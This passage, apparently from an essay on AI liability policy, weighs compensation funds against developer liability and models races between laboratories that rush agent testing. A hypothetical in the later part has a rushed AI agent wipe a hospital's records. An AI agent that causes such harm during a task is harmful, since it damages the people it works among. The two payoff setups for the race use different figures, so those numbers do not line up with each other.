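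The dock's owner did not have to bear a loss for someone else's benefit, but an AI exemption would require victims to do so. If Hugging Face bears the cost of July, it pays for an American lead that mostly benefits other people. A government that thinks the lead is worth it can pay the victims itself. In 1986 Congress restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers because it feared that they would stop production, but it also set up a fund for people injured by vaccines. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that the vaccine prevents. In the three-point version of the earlier example, the country could compensate every victim and still be $1 billion better off. Supporters of an exemption who oppose such a fund are asking for more than their argument requires. However, a fund paid for by a flat tax would give developers less reason to be careful than liability does,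 because safe and dangerous developers would pay the same amount.

Corrective justice supports liability less strongly where nobody did anything wrong. The ship's crew deliberately used the dock to save the ship, whereas a developer may have taken every reasonable precaution and had no idea that its agent would hurt anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether such a developer owes repair. The theory also gives almost no support to the punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses, because they would far exceed any victim's loss.

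### Races between developers

Competition can also push each developer to take risks it would not take without rivals. Suppose two laboratories are about to release agents, and the first to do so earns $10 billion. Each can test fully or rush. If both do the same, each has an even chance of being first, worth $5 billion. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance. Rushing also causes accidents, which cost the laboratory $2 billion in lost business and outsiders $6 billion.

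Suppose two laboratories must each choose between testing and rushing. If one tests, the other earns $7 billion by rushing and $5 billion by testing. If one rushes, the other earns $3 billion by rushing and $1 billion by testing. Each earns more by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn $3 billion, although both would have earned $5 billion if they had tested. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a similar race and found that the danger can grow as more teams join, and when each team knows how advanced the others are.

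Liability can stop this race. Once a laboratory expects to pay for more than $2 billion of the harm it does to outsiders, it does better by testing, whatever its rival does. Both laboratories then earn more than they would under an exemption, so companies could gain from being liable.

The competitiveness argument is strongest when only one side is liable. If the American laboratory must pay for all the harm and a foreign rival pays nothing, the rival rushes while the American laboratory tests and has a 10% chance of winning. An exemption would make the American laboratory rush too, raising its chance to 50% and its expected earnings by $2 billion, but it would cost outsiders another $6 billion. The country gains only if an American win is worth more than $10 billion to people other than the laboratory. That may well be true of a decisive military technology, but it is much less likely for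 a slightly better shopping agent. A rival that wants American customers would also face some liability.

Even if every laboratory is liable for harm caused by its own agents, the law does not make it liable for speeding up its rivals. Suppose one laboratory releases an agent early, a second cuts its own testing to catch up, and the second laboratory's agent wipes a hospital's records. The hospital can sue the second laboratory but not the first. Weil gives the example of a leading developer that publishes details of its model and training, which helps slower laboratories catch up and pushes the leaders to move faster with less care. He thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to make that developer pay for what follows, because the chain of causes is too long and runs through other companies' own decisions.

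This gap matters when an accident could cost more than a laboratory is worth. If every laboratory could pay for all the harm it caused, the gap would matter little, because the second laboratory would cut its testing only when the gain exceeded the added danger. Minimum testing rules for every laboratory could slow them all at once, as could the kind of agreement for which Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver. American rules could reach a Chinese laboratory that sells in the United States, but Washington would need an agreement with Beijing to bind one that does not.
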